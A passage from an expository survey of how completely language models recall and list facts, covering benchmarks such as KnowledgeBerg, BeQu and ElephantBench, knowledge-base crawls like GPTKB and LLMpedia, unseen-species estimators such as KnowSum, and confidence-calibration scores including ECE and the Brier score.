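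Small models wrote a seemingly random number of entries, sometimes leaving some out and sometimes inventing extra ones. Larger models wrote the right number, but how large a model had to be depended on its family and the amount of training data. With 32,000 diarists, an OPT model with 125 million weights answered 92% of the questions perfectly. The smallest Pythia model, with 70 million weights, answered 22% perfectly, and the smallest Flan-T5, with about 80 million, answered 13%.

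Prato and colleagues also merged each diarist's entries into one training document. Every model improved greatly, and even the smallest Flan-T5 was nearly perfect. With separate entries, it had scored 13%. The diarists were spread evenly over one to eight entries, so a model that wrote flawless entries but guessed at random how many to write would be right one time in eight, or 12.5%. The smallest Flan-T5 could evidently store and reproduce the text, but it was no better than chance at stopping after the right number of entries.

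Merging removes the stopping problem because the answer now ends where a document the model has memorised ends. Real subjects probably also vary in whether their items appear together. Many web pages list all 88 constellations, but the people born in Princeton are scattered over thousands of biographies.

### Do the models know how much they know?

Prato and colleagues conclude that large enough models know how much they know about a topic. Their results do show that a model can gather facts from separate documents and stop in the right place. The training data did not contain the full answers for the test diarists, and a model could not get 92% of such strict questions right by luck.

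But because the headings are numbered, a model can succeed without knowing the total. After writing Tom's fourth entry, it only has to determine whether it has learned anything under the heading "Tom's Diary Entry 5", and it can repeat this check after each entry until the answer is no. The small models carried on and invented entries, so stopping correctly is still an achievement, but it only requires judging one labelled item at a time.

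Another of their experiments fits this explanation. They gave OPT and Pythia models the beginning of an answer, with entries missing or out of order, and let the models continue. Given the first entry and then the third, the models continued in numerical order with the fourth and fifth instead of going back for the second. Given the last entry and then the first, they continued with the second and third but later skipped some entries, including the last. They may have suppressed the last entry because it was already in the text, much as Yan and Jia's models suppressed earlier cities.

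For the set of 32,000 diarists, the models were also trained on 28,800 worked examples of where to stop, all in the same format as the test. Prato and colleagues acknowledge that the ability may not extend to other topics, and that they did not check whether the models could still write ordinary text after this training.

The finding that accuracy did not fall as the number of entries rose to eight is weak evidence about longer lists. A model that includes each entry with an independent probability of 99% would write a complete list 92% of the time for eight entries and 41% of the time for 88.

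A stronger test would replace the numbers with headings that have no order, so that no entry indicates whether another follows. Most real sets also lack a built-in order. Listing the constellations alphabetically helps a little, since a model that has reached Vulpecula, the last of the 88 names, has good reason to stop. But reaching Vulpecula doesn't show whether the model left out Pyxis.

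## How complete models' lists are

Researchers measure completeness by comparing a model's answer with a reference set, which may be a short official list or every documented fact about a person or place. *REAP* (2026) describes LM-KBC, a series of competitions that has posed closed-book questions with no, one or many correct answers since 2022. In the larger tests of 2026, even the best models left out much of the reference set.

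### Lists with a fixed membership

For *KnowledgeBerg*, Zhang and colleagues wrote 1,183 requests for lists and took the reference sets from textbooks, official websites and similar sources. The sets have 5 to 161 members, with a median of 12. Among 11 open models, F1 scores ranged from 5.26% for Qwen3.5-0.8B to 36.88% for Llama-3.3-70B, and only one other model exceeded 30%.

Rare slips over a long list can't explain such low scores, because every correct item raises F1. The published scores don't separate omissions from false additions. Newer and larger models did not always do better. Qwen3.5-27B scored 12.16%, while the older and much smaller Gemma-3-4B scored 16.51%.

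The benchmark also has 4,800 multiple-choice questions about the same sets. One set contains the parts of the digestive tract given in training materials from the US National Cancer Institute. A question about this set asks whether more parts come before the stomach or after it (three come before and four after). The rank correlation between F1 on a list and accuracy on its questions was practically zero (0.0023), even though a model that lists a set well should have an advantage on such questions.

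When Zhang and colleagues then put the complete set in the prompt, average accuracy rose only from 31.9% to 33.9%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning without the set gave 34.1%, and doing both gave 46.8%. So a complete list barely helped models that answered without reasoning, and a better list from memory would not have helped them much either. Pooling the models may also hide a link between listing and answering within each model, since the larger Qwen models listed badly and answered well, while Mistral-Small did the reverse.

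Missing items matter more once a model reasons well. Gemini-3-Flash answered 65.2% of the questions correctly when it reasoned step by step. Zhang and colleagues examined 100 of its errors and traced 42 to missing or false members of the set and 38 to mistakes such as miscounting.

### Everything a model states about a subject

Giordano and Razniewski (2026), in *Beyond Questions*, tested a much more open request. In their benchmark, BeQu, the model is given a subject from Wikipedia and told to return "all facts that you know" as short statements, each giving one property of the subject and its value (for a building, the name of its architect). The prompt suggests 50 to 100 statements or more for very popular subjects and 5 or 10 for less popular ones. If the model doesn't know the subject, it is told to return an empty list.

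Another model built the reference set by extracting statements from the subject's Wikipedia article and from excerpts of up to 20 web pages. A judge model then measured precision by checking whether passages from these sources supported each statement in the answer, and completeness by checking whether the answer covered each reference statement. In a small check, the judge's verdicts matched those of human raters 83% of the time.

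In the version of October 2026, Giordano and Razniewski compared 20 models on 500 randomly chosen subjects. Seven of them show the range (figures are percentages):

| Model | Precision | Completeness | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.1 | 26.4 | 37.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.9 | 25.0 | 37.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 39.3 | 34.9 | 37.0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 52.8 | 26.9 | 35.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58.2 | 24.5 | 34.5 |
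| GPT-5 Nano | 82.7 | 8.9 | 16.0 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 44.5 | 6.7 | 11.7 |

No model covered more than 35% of the reference statements, although precision reached 82.7%. Most of the statements that lowered precision were unconfirmed rather than shown to be false. Across all the models, the sources contradicted 7.0% of the models' statements and neither supported nor contradicted 43.8%.

In a preliminary run on the Donald L. Conner House, a listed historic building in the United States, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave the architect, address and year of construction. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote only five statements and left out all three facts. GPT-5.4 gave the wrong architect and location.

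Models that wrote more statements did not always give more complete answers. Qwen3.5 27B wrote about 60 statements per subject and covered 16.6% of the reference set, while GPT-5.4 wrote about 20 and covered 26.4%. Asking for more statements raised completeness only modestly and lowered precision. When the suggested number for popular subjects went from 5–10 to 100–200, GPT-5.4's completeness rose from 20.7% to 27.4% and its precision fell from 65.9% to 55.1%. DeepSeek V3.2's completeness rose from 19.6% to 27.2% and its precision fell from 55.6% to 32.1%.

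Restricting GPT-5.4 to a fixed list of relations, or kinds of fact, in the style of Schema.org, a shared vocabulary for describing things on web pages, raised its precision from 54.9% to 77.3% but lowered its completeness from 24.6% to 11.7%. When the model could choose its own relations in the same style, completeness recovered to 22.2%, so the fixed list caused most of the loss.

Giordano and Razniewski also made up 100 subjects, such as the "Valdora Strait", for which the right answer is an empty list. GPT-5.4 wrote statements about 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 about 43 and Llama 4 Scout about 91. Caution therefore can't explain why Llama 4 Scout covered so little of the reference set for real subjects.

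### Not knowing and not saying

A fact may be missing from an answer because the model can't produce it even when asked directly, or because the model could produce it but leaves it out. A new prompt or setting may bring out a fact that the model leaves out, but it can't supply one that isn't in the weights.

Results from Claude Opus 4.6 are the best evidence that models omit facts they can recall. Giordano and Razniewski varied its reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much thinking the model does. It returned an empty list for 90 of the 500 subjects at low effort and for 15 at high effort. From low to high effort, the average answer grew from 11 statements to 23, completeness rose from 17.2% to 30.6%, and precision fell from 70.8% to 54.2%. The weights were the same, so apart from lucky guesses, the correct facts that appeared at high effort were also available to the model at low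 effort.

The empty lists account for only a small part of the change. If Opus had filled in 75 of them as completely as its other low-effort answers, completeness would have risen by about 3 points instead of the actual 13. Most of the gain came from longer answers, which had 12 more statements per subject. Multiplying length by precision suggests that the sources supported about five of those 12, so at low effort the model left out a good deal of correct material and even more unsupported material.

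Models may have had trouble recalling some of these facts, rather than just leaving them out, since Calderon and colleagues found that thinking helps models recall facts they can't produce directly. But more effort barely helped GPT-5.4 or Gemini 3.1 Pro on BeQu, where their F1 scores varied by less than three points. Giordano and Razniewski attribute the change in Opus mainly to its making claims more readily, and its drop in precision fits that explanation.

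GPT-5.4 returned an empty list for 32 of 100 people, compared with at most 16 of 100 subjects in any of nine other categories, such as places and events. Giordano and Razniewski suspect that safety training made the model reluctant to describe people. Its completeness was 13.5% for people and 39.6% for events. Excluding the empty lists would raise the figure for people to about 20%, close to the model's overall scores for places and artefacts.

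However, DeepSeek V3.2 and Llama 4 Scout also had their lowest scores on people, so people may be harder subjects. The prompt told the models to return an empty list for an unknown subject, and many people with a Wikipedia article are obscure. Asking GPT-5.4 direct questions about the 32 people would show how many it knew.

Results from successive GPT models are further evidence that completeness depends on more than stored knowledge. In an earlier experiment on 200 subjects, F1 rose unevenly from 19.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 50.7% for GPT-5.5, with scores of 23.2% for GPT-5, 45.3% for GPT-5.1 and 28.4% for GPT-5.2. (A different judge produced these scores, so they aren't comparable with the table above.) The dips were due to low completeness. GPT-5.2, for example, had the highest precision of the series, 86%, but covered only 17% of the reference statements.

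Changes in how much OpenAI's models tend to write more plausibly explain why their completeness fell, rose and fell again within a few versions. The models are unlikely to have lost a large share of their knowledge, regained it and lost it again, since GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 had both encoded more than 90% of the facts on WikiProfile. If the changes do come from how much the models write, a ranking by completeness partly reflects answering style.

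### Both accounts of a disputed fact

Models also omit items when the complete list has only two. ElephantBench, the test in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, has 1,094 questions on which sources disagree. One is about Mother Teresa's reported birth date, which is 26 August 1910 on one website and 27 August on another.

Of 32 models, Kimi-K3, an open model from July 2026, did best, giving every account with no errors on 52.4% of the questions. Gemini-3.1-Pro reached 50.4% and GPT-5.5 reached 50.2%. On nearly all the other questions, these three models gave one account and left out the other. They failed outright on fewer than 3%. GPT-5.6-Sol is newer than GPT-5.5 but scored lower, at 45.0%, and Claude Sonnet 5 scored 37.8%.

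Part of the shortfall seems to come from what the models learned. The researchers counted the documents supporting each account in a collection of web pages, which stood in for the models' undisclosed training data. When support for the less common account was one standard deviation higher, the rate of complete answers was about 15 percentage points higher. Greater support for the more common account was mainly associated with fewer outright failures and more one-sided answers.

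But models also leave out accounts they have stored. Turning on reasoning raised GPT-5.6-Sol's rate of complete answers by 14 percentage points, so the second account must often have been in its weights already. Reasoning can also lead a model to leave an account out. In two examples, a model gave both accounts without reasoning, but with reasoning it treated one as the consensus and dropped the other.

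Whether this is a fault depends on what the user wants. Someone filling in a date of birth needs the best-supported date, while a historian may need both dates. The researchers required independent support for every account but acknowledge that some may still be errors in the sources.

Combining models helped considerably. For 81.2% of the questions, at least one of the 32 models gave a complete answer, though this figure assumes that someone can pick out the best response each time. For the remaining 206 questions, no model gave every account.

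### Crawling a model for facts

A benchmark covers only the subjects that its designers chose. Knowledge materialisation, the crawling method introduced earlier, lets the model's own answers supply the subjects. GPTKB, the best-known series of such crawls, starts from the American engineer Vannevar Bush and works as follows:

1. The model receives the name of a subject and writes statements about it.
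2. A second prompt separates the named things in those statements, such as people and places, from plain values, such as dates.
3. The software checks which named things are new and adds them to a queue.
4. Each item in the queue becomes a subject in turn.

In the first large crawl, described in *Enabling LLM Knowledge Analysis via Extensive Materialization* (2024), the page on Vienna has 58 statements that appear correct, but they mostly cover things the city is famous for. Most of the statements about the cartoonist Jorge Cham are also correct, but the model made up a spouse for him.

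The third step is hard because the same name can refer to different things. "Munich", for example, can mean a city or a 2005 film. *Constructing Disambiguated Knowledge Bases from Large Language Models at Scale* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) describes the latest version, GPTKB 2.0, in which every item has a short description and a model compares each new name with similar items already found. The crawl took 70 days, cost about $7,000 and produced 38.4 million statements and 1.6 million distinct items. GPT-5.1 wrote the statements and GPT-5-mini did most of the sorting and matching.

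Because the result is a database, a user can look up all the names that have a given attribute. Models recall facts poorly in that direction. A search for members of the Eurozone returned 365 items when the software identified things by name alone. When it also used descriptions, the search returned 30, which is more than the true number of 21 partly because it counted countries and their governments separately.

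Human evaluators judged 94.5% of a sample of 200 statements true and 2.0% false, and an automated check of 1,000 statements found 92.8% true. The previous version, *GPTKB v1.5* (Hu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), extracted 100 million statements from GPT-4.1 and found 75.5% true and 19.5% false.

Better facts explain only part of this improvement. Much of it comes from adding descriptions that make clear what a statement is about, such as which Munich. *GPTKB 2.0* (Hu, Nguyen and Razniewski, 2026) reports that the share of statements judged true fell from 92.8% to 80.0% when the automated judge wasn't shown these descriptions. The older version had no descriptions, so its 75.5% is better compared with the 80.0%.

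In a sample of 1,000 items from the crawl, 36.8% were missing from Wikidata, and evaluators could confirm that 90.5% of a sample of such items exist. Even so, Hu and colleagues expect that the crawl missed many obscure facts. Over the first 500,000 items, roughly one in six mentions of a named thing introduced a new one, and that share stayed stable, so the crawl was not yet running out of new subjects.

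### Does a crawl ever finish?

A crawl finishes when the model's answers stop mentioning new names. Giordano and Razniewski tested whether this happens by limiting crawls to narrow topics. With GPT-4.1-mini, all 30 repeated English runs finished. They found an average of 163 names for the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, 274 for Germany's DAX 40 share index and about 1,670 for ancient Babylon. Other models behaved very differently on Babylon:

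| Model | Runs that finished | Average names found | Average statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 of 10 | 1,670 | 11,671 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 2 of 2 | 960 | 5,689 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2 of 2 | 737 | 4,131 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0 of 2 | 440,000 | 2.5 million |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0 of 2 | 190,000 | 1.2 million |
| Teuken 7B | 0 of 2 | 5,199 | 16,550 |

The researchers stopped the unfinished runs after 96 hours. Most of the extra output from Llama 4 Scout and DeepSeek-R1 was invented or off topic. Llama 4 Scout, for example, made up database codes and listed Iraq's central bank, which was founded in 1947. Teuken kept repeating a syllable in a king's name, and each longer version counted as a new name. Even GPT-4.1-mini failed to finish in Italian, German and French, because it kept rewording names it had already given, such as "government of Elam" and "government of Elam during the Babylonian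 period".

A crawl can finish without finding everything. Repeated Babylon runs with GPT-4.1-mini produced similar totals, but on average only 58% of the names in one run had a counterpart in another, even counting close equivalents. Exact overlap was 51% for the best-known names and 22% for names missing from Wikidata. Each run therefore probably missed some obscure names that the model could produce.

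### Articles written from memory

In *LLMpedia*, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) used the same approach to generate encyclopedia articles, following the links in each article to choose the next subjects. GPT-5-mini wrote about a million articles. The researchers randomly sampled 1,000 subjects, found Wikipedia articles for 567 of them, and checked up to ten claims about each. Wikipedia supported 68.4% of the claims, contradicted 1.2%, and neither supported nor contradicted 30.5%.

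Wikipedia supported 94.0% of the claims about subjects one link away from the starting article but only 56.0% six links away, while the share it contradicted never exceeded 2%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model does not assert more falsehoods about remote subjects. The evidence doesn't establish this, because an invented detail about an obscure subject is as hard to refute as a true one is to confirm. In *LLMPEDIA*, a companion paper on the project's website, Saeed and Razniewski (2026) accept that the claims Wikipedia neither supports nor contradicts could be true or false.

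The companion paper also describes the model's main failure as "silence, not error". But the audit checked only claims in the articles, so the undecided 30.5% doesn't measure what the model left out. Saeed and Razniewski themselves warn that an omission doesn't show that the model lacks the knowledge, because it wrote each article only once.

The subjects varied widely between models. Saeed and Razniewski ran GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.3-70B from the same starting point and compared the first 120,000 articles from each. Only 7.3% of subjects appeared in all three collections. They interpret the low overlap as a real difference in knowledge, but it also reflects which links each crawl happened to follow before it stopped.

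### Flaws in the reference sets

One objection to low completeness scores is that the reference sets are themselves incomplete. For BeQu, Giordano and Razniewski measured this problem by collecting up to 200 web pages for each of 100 subjects. The usual 20 pages held only 41% of the information in the larger collections. Some statements that the judge counted as unsupported must therefore be true, so the published precision is too low.

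Using more web pages would probably lower completeness scores, because the extra pages would add obscure facts that models are less likely to mention. The small number of pages is therefore a poor explanation for scores below 35%.

A second, stronger objection to those scores is that the reference sets contain facts that nobody would volunteer. For example, one model described the Ramal de Braga, in Portugal, as a railway line and gave its connections, operator and length, but the judge counted the fact that it is a branch line as missing. A good human-written article would also miss many such facts, so its score against the same references would be a more useful target than 100%.

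*KnowledgeBerg* has a similar weakness. The 88 constellations form a definite set, but models must also list the "important parts and terms" of the switch assemblies that move trains between tracks in India. The reference list has ten entries, one of which is "Bolts". A railway engineer could write a sensible list and still score badly. Zhang and colleagues excluded disputed topics, but an undisputed set can still depend on one source's choice of what to include.

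Estimates made without a reference set avoid these problems but need other assumptions. The problems also matter less when researchers compare answers scored against the same reference set. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 covered much more of the same set at high effort than at low effort, and trivial or missing reference facts can't explain that difference.

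## Estimating what a model knows but has not listed

Without a reference set, researchers can still estimate what a model leaves out. They ask the model for the same kind of list many times, count how often each item appears, and use the rare items to estimate how many others have yet to appear.

### Counting the items seen once

The method comes from ecology. In the early 1940s the naturalist Alexander Corbet spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species he would find in another two years. A formula that I. J. Good and George Toulmin published in 1956 estimates the number as 118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … = 75, as Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu recount in *Estimating the number of unseen species* (2015).

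Suppose a model names a theorem 26 times. Ten theorems appear once, five appear twice and two appear three times, which makes 17 different theorems. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next draw is new is the number of items seen once divided by the number of draws, here 10/26, or 38%. The reason is that ten of the 26 draws gave a theorem that appears nowhere else in the sample, so each of those ten would have been new if it had come last. (Researchers also use facts that appear once in the training text to predict a model's errors.)

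The Good–Toulmin formula predicts how many new theorems 26 more draws would give: 10 − 5 + 2 = 7. To see where the alternating signs come from, take a theorem that appears λ times in an average sample. The chance that the first sample misses it and a second one contains it is

e^(−λ) × (1 − e^(−λ)) = e^(−λ)λ − e^(−λ)λ²/2 + e^(−λ)λ³/6 − …

The terms on the right are the chances of seeing the theorem exactly once, twice and three times. Adding them up over all theorems gives the expected number seen once, minus the expected number seen twice, plus the expected number seen three times, and so on.

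For a further sample t times as large as the first, the estimator multiplies the count of items seen s times by tˢ. This works well up to t = 1 but soon becomes unreliable beyond that. With t = 10, the example gives 100 − 500 + 2,000 = 1,600 new theorems from 260 further draws, which is impossible. Orlitsky and colleagues cut the sum off at a random point and average over the possible cut-offs, which shrinks the later terms. They proved that this smoothed estimator is accurate for t up to about the logarithm of the number of draws in the first sample, and that no estimator can be accurate for much larger t on every possible distribution.

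### How KnowSum works

Li, Xin and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Unseen Capabilities*, applied the smoothed estimator to nine language models. Their method, KnowSum, counts theorems in five steps:

1. **Generate.** The model receives the same request for 20 theorem names 30,000 times, at a temperature of 1. The prompt asks for variety and for rare theorems.
2. **Verify.** The software looks up each name on Wikipedia and two mathematical websites and discards any it can't find.
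3. **Cluster.** Names that lead to the same page, such as "Pythagorean theorem" and "Theorem of Pythagoras", become one item.
4. **Count.** The software counts the theorems that appeared once (n₁), twice (n₂) and so on.
5. **Extrapolate.** The smoothed estimator turns these counts into a number of unseen theorems.

For diseases, the model receives the same prompt 3,000 times, each time requesting 50 names, and the software checks its answers against the Disease Ontology, a catalogue of 11,872 human diseases.

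The estimator is a weighted sum of the first k counts:

unseen(t) = h₁n₁ + h₂n₂ + … + hₖnₖ, where hₛ = −(−t)ˢ × P(B ≥ s)

Here B is the number of successes in k independent trials, each with a 1/(t + 1) chance of success. Li and colleagues set t to 100, so for theorems they were predicting the result of three million more lists. They chose k from 6, 8 and 10 by testing which value best predicted held-out answers. The seen knowledge ratio is the share of the estimated total that has already appeared:

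seen knowledge ratio = seen / (seen + unseen)

The models are now old, so the results are useful mainly for judging the method:

| Model | Theorems seen | Theorems estimated | Ratio | Diseases seen | Diseases estimated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 0.84 | 1,777 | 7,564 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3-3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 0.78 | 1,374 | 3,002 | 0.46 |
| Mistral-7B | 753 | 1,194 | 0.63 | 859 | 1,276 | 0.67 |
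| GPT-4o | 702 | 1,189 | 0.59 | 589 | 1,096 | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 444 | 1,162 | 0.38 | 763 | 763 | 1.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 868 | 1,064 | 0.82 | 523 | 706 | 0.74 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 0.19 | 298 | 306 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 0.61 | 193 | 752 | 0.26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 0.60 | 213 | 686 | 0.31 |

Llama-3-70B named 1,777 diseases, and the estimate implies that it could name nearly 5,800 more. The estimates also change some rankings. GPT-3.5 Turbo named more theorems than GPT-4o but has a lower estimated total. Li and colleagues find this plausible because GPT-4o had more training data.

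### How far to trust the totals

Li and colleagues tested the estimator by hiding part of the answers and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close, but the tests covered only t = 1, 2 and 3. The published totals use t = 100, well above the logarithm of 600,000 draws, which is about 13. Orlitsky and colleagues also warn that adding the number of items already seen to such a prediction gives a "not necessarily good" estimate of the total.

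Li and colleagues chose t = 100 because the estimates levelled off at around t = 80. This plateau doesn't show that the model has little left to list, because the formula makes the estimates level off whatever the model knows. As t grows with k fixed at 8, the weights approach 8, −28, 56, −70, 56, −28, 8 and −1, and the estimate approaches the corresponding weighted sum.

Weights this large also make the estimate sensitive to tiny changes in the counts. At t = 100 and k = 8, a theorem seen three times adds about 52 to the unseen total, and a theorem seen four times subtracts about 65. If one theorem had appeared four times instead of three, the estimate would have dropped by about 118, which is more than DeepSeek-V3's total estimate of 93 unseen theorems at the same settings.

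Some of the published totals contradict each other. Li and colleagues made separate estimates for anatomical diseases, which affect a particular part of the body, and for all human diseases. A model can't know more anatomical diseases than diseases overall, yet the estimates for Mistral-7B are 1,723 anatomical diseases and 1,276 diseases overall. Similarly, the estimates for theorems are higher than those for all mathematical results, which also include lemmas, laws and similar items, by 241 to 203 for DeepSeek-V3 and 515 to 478 for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

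In another application, the ratio mostly reflects the choice of k. Li and colleagues gave the models 340 biomedical questions with source documents and, whenever an answer was correct, counted the subject keywords attached to the documents. If every keyword had appeared exactly once, the formula would give a seen knowledge ratio of 0.15 for k = 6, 0.12 for k = 8 and 0.10 for k = 10. Eight of the nine published ratios equal the value for the k that the researchers used, so readers can learn almost nothing from them about how those eight models differ.

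### Later estimators

*The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (Eriksson, 2026) improves the tools for this kind of extrapolation. It treats how many new items a further sample will contain and how many items exist as separate questions, which KnowSum merges. It also allows for items that arrive in sets, which suits theorem names better because a model is unlikely to repeat a name within a list of 20.

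For long extrapolations, Eriksson adds an assumption about rare items, namely that their frequencies follow a power law. If S is the number of different items seen, the predicted number of new ones is

new = S × ((1 + t)^α − 1), where α = n₁/S

In the earlier example with 17 theorems, the estimate depends heavily on the formula. With t = 100, Eriksson's formula predicts about 240 new theorems, while KnowSum's predicts 24, 49 or 107, depending on whether k is 6, 8 or 10. Chao1, a common estimator in ecology, puts the number of unseen items at n₁²/(2n₂), which is only 10 here. A sample of 26 draws is far too small to extrapolate this far, and Li and colleagues report that their own totals changed little with k. But even with a larger sample, every long extrapolation has to assume how quickly probabilities fall among the rarest items, because the sample doesn't show this.

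*UCS* (2026) addresses the instability by adding corrections to the smoothed estimator, such as fitting a smooth curve to the counts. However, its purpose is to choose worked examples for prompts, not to measure knowledge.

Errors in matching names affect all of these formulas, because they all rely on the rarest items. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which applies Chao1 to model outputs, notes that counting two wordings of the same item separately inflates the number of items seen once. KnowSum reduces this problem by matching names to web pages, but this allows other errors. For example, Mistral-7B's most frequent "theorems" include "List of theorems", which appeared 574 times and passed the check because Wikipedia has a page with that title.

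### Knowledge or variety?

The estimate of 201 theorems for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is hard to believe as a measure of knowledge, because the estimate for Llama-3-3B, a far smaller model, is 1,331.

Li and colleagues say that each model received 30,000 requests for theorems, but their counts imply that Claude received only about 5,000. Three of its most frequent theorems each appeared exactly 4,994 times, and each made up 5.4% of its verified names, or roughly one name in every list of 20. By the same reasoning, Claude wrote about 1,090 lists of diseases instead of 3,000. But DeepSeek-V3 wrote all 30,000 lists of theorems and produced only 148 different theorems, so the number of requests can't be the main reason for such low totals.

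The models rank very differently on a separate test of factual knowledge. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) tested models on up to 1,400 questions, ranging from the capital of Norway to the river that a stream in northern Russia flows into. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.6%, DeepSeek-V3 68.8%, GPT-4o 65.4% and GPT-3.5 Turbo 62.2%. Claude and DeepSeek-V3 scored highest of the four but have the lowest estimated totals of theorems. Few of the questions concern mathematics, but it's unlikely that the two models with the broadest knowledge would know only a fifth as many theorems as the others.

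The better explanation is that DeepSeek-V3 and Claude kept writing nearly the same list. DeepSeek-V3 named the Pythagorean theorem 29,999 times in 30,000 lists, and even its eighth most frequent theorem appeared 26,967 times. Llama-3-70B's most frequent theorem appeared 19,825 times and its eighth 9,936 times, which left more places in its lists for rare theorems. A model that repeats itself lists few items only once or twice, and the estimator can't detect missing items without them.

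Li and colleagues' test of variety supports this explanation for two of the models with low totals. They gave each model two prompts, 1,000 times each, asking for a possible use of language models and for a job that a language model might dream of having. These prompts hardly test knowledge, since almost any sensible answer counts. DeepSeek-V3 gave only 17 different uses and seven jobs, and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave 21 uses and three jobs. Claude's results were mixed, with 696 uses, more than any other model, but only 133 jobs. How much a model repeats itself evidently depends on the prompt as well as the model.

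In *Sampling More, Getting Less*, Banayeeanzade, Yang and colleagues (2026) found direct evidence that a model can know items it rarely samples. They asked Llama-3.1-8B to name a random US state, a question with a known set of answers, and examined its probabilities for each next token. The model ranked the tokens that could lead to a state's name above all the others. The researchers could get all the states with equal probability and no invalid answers by keeping exactly the right number of top-ranked tokens at each step. Ordinary sampling methods could not do this because most of the probability was on a few states. Raising the temperature spread the answers out but also let in more invalid ones.

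Newer models repeat themselves too. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that GPT-5.5, when asked for a random city in the world, kept answering "Valparaíso, Chile". Counting the different cities it gives in response to that prompt would far underestimate how many it knows.

KnowSum's results for a single model also depend on the prompt and the sampling settings. Li and colleagues found that the number of items seen and the estimated total generally rose with clearer instructions, longer lists, a temperature of 1 instead of 0.7, and sampling from all tokens instead of only the most probable ones. They adopted the settings that produced the most items. But changing the temperature doesn't change the model's weights, so the estimate can't be a measure of the weights alone. At best, it predicts how many items the model would eventually write if someone kept repeating the same prompt with the same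 settings. A theorem that the model would name only when asked about a particular branch of mathematics may never appear, however many lists the researchers collect.

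## How confidence is scored

Users might be able to tell which of a model's theorems to trust if the model attaches a confidence to each one, but not from an estimate of how many it could name. Researchers score confidence over many answers because a single answer isn't enough to check it. Even a well-calibrated model can be right or wrong on any one answer it gives 70% confidence.

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets seven right. Its stated confidence might be 90% on every answer, 70% on every answer, or 95% on the seven right answers and 15% on the three wrong ones. Accuracy is the same in all three cases, so any difference in score comes from the stated confidence.

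### Calibration error and the overconfidence gap

A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) sorts answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90%, and plots the share of right answers in each bin. If the model is perfectly calibrated, the points lie on the diagonal. For a model that is right 70% of the time, always saying 70% gives a single point on the diagonal, and always saying 90% gives a single point below it. If the model says 95% for every right answer and 15% for every wrong one, the diagram has two points slightly off the diagonal, at 100% and 0% accuracy.

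The diagram doesn't show how many answers each bin holds. Expected calibration error (ECE) takes this into account by averaging the distances between accuracy and confidence, weighted by the number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |accuracy in bin b − mean confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. If 70% of a model's answers are correct, always saying 90% gives an ECE of 0.20, and always saying 70% gives 0. Saying 95% for the correct answers and 15% for the wrong ones gives 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.08.

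ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence. For this reason Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, also report a signed gap, which they borrow from psychology:

overconfidence = mean confidence − accuracy

The 11 models in their study averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy, so the gap was +9 points. In the ten-answer example, the gap is +20 points for always saying 90% and 0 for always saying 70%. Saying 95% for the seven right answers and 15% for the three wrong ones gives a gap of only +1 point, because confidence is 5 points too low on each right answer and 15 points too high on each wrong one, and these errors nearly cancel.

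### The Brier score and honest reporting

The Brier score avoids bins by comparing each confidence directly with the outcome:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

The Brier score is the average of (pᵢ − yᵢ)² over all answers, where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. If a model gets 7 of 10 answers right and gives 90% confidence for every answer, it scores (7 × 0.1² + 3 × 0.9²) / 10 = 0.25. Giving 70% for every answer scores 0.21, and giving 95% for the right answers and 15% for the wrong ones scores 0.0085.

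The score comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, used an almost identical example, with ten forecasts and three days of rain. Forecasting a 30% chance of rain every day scored 0.42, twice the 0.21 above, because Brier added the squared errors for "rain" and "no rain". The real forecasts, which varied from day to day, scored 0.19 on the same scale.

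Brier wanted a score that forecasters couldn't improve by saying something other than what they believed. To see why this one works, suppose an answer has probability p of being right and the model states q. The expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The last term doesn't depend on q, and the squared term is zero only when q equals p, so the expected loss is smallest when the model's stated confidence equals the true probability. If p is 70%, the expected loss is 0.21 for a stated confidence of 70%, 0.25 for 90% and 0.30 for 100%.

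Some sensible-looking scores encourage exaggeration. If the loss were the distance between the stated confidence q and the outcome, the expected loss at p = 70% would be 0.7 − 0.4q. That is 0.42 for honestly stating 70% but only 0.30 for stating 100%. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if forecasters get the best expected result only by reporting what they believe. This property matters most when developers use a score in training, as they do when they base rewards on the Brier score.

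The Brier score also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that guesses among four options and reports 25% confidence has an expected score of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, which *Confidence Bench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses as its baseline. This is better than the 0.21 for always saying 70% in the example, even though the guesser knows nothing. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only on the same set of questions.

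One remedy is a skill score, which measures improvement over a reference:

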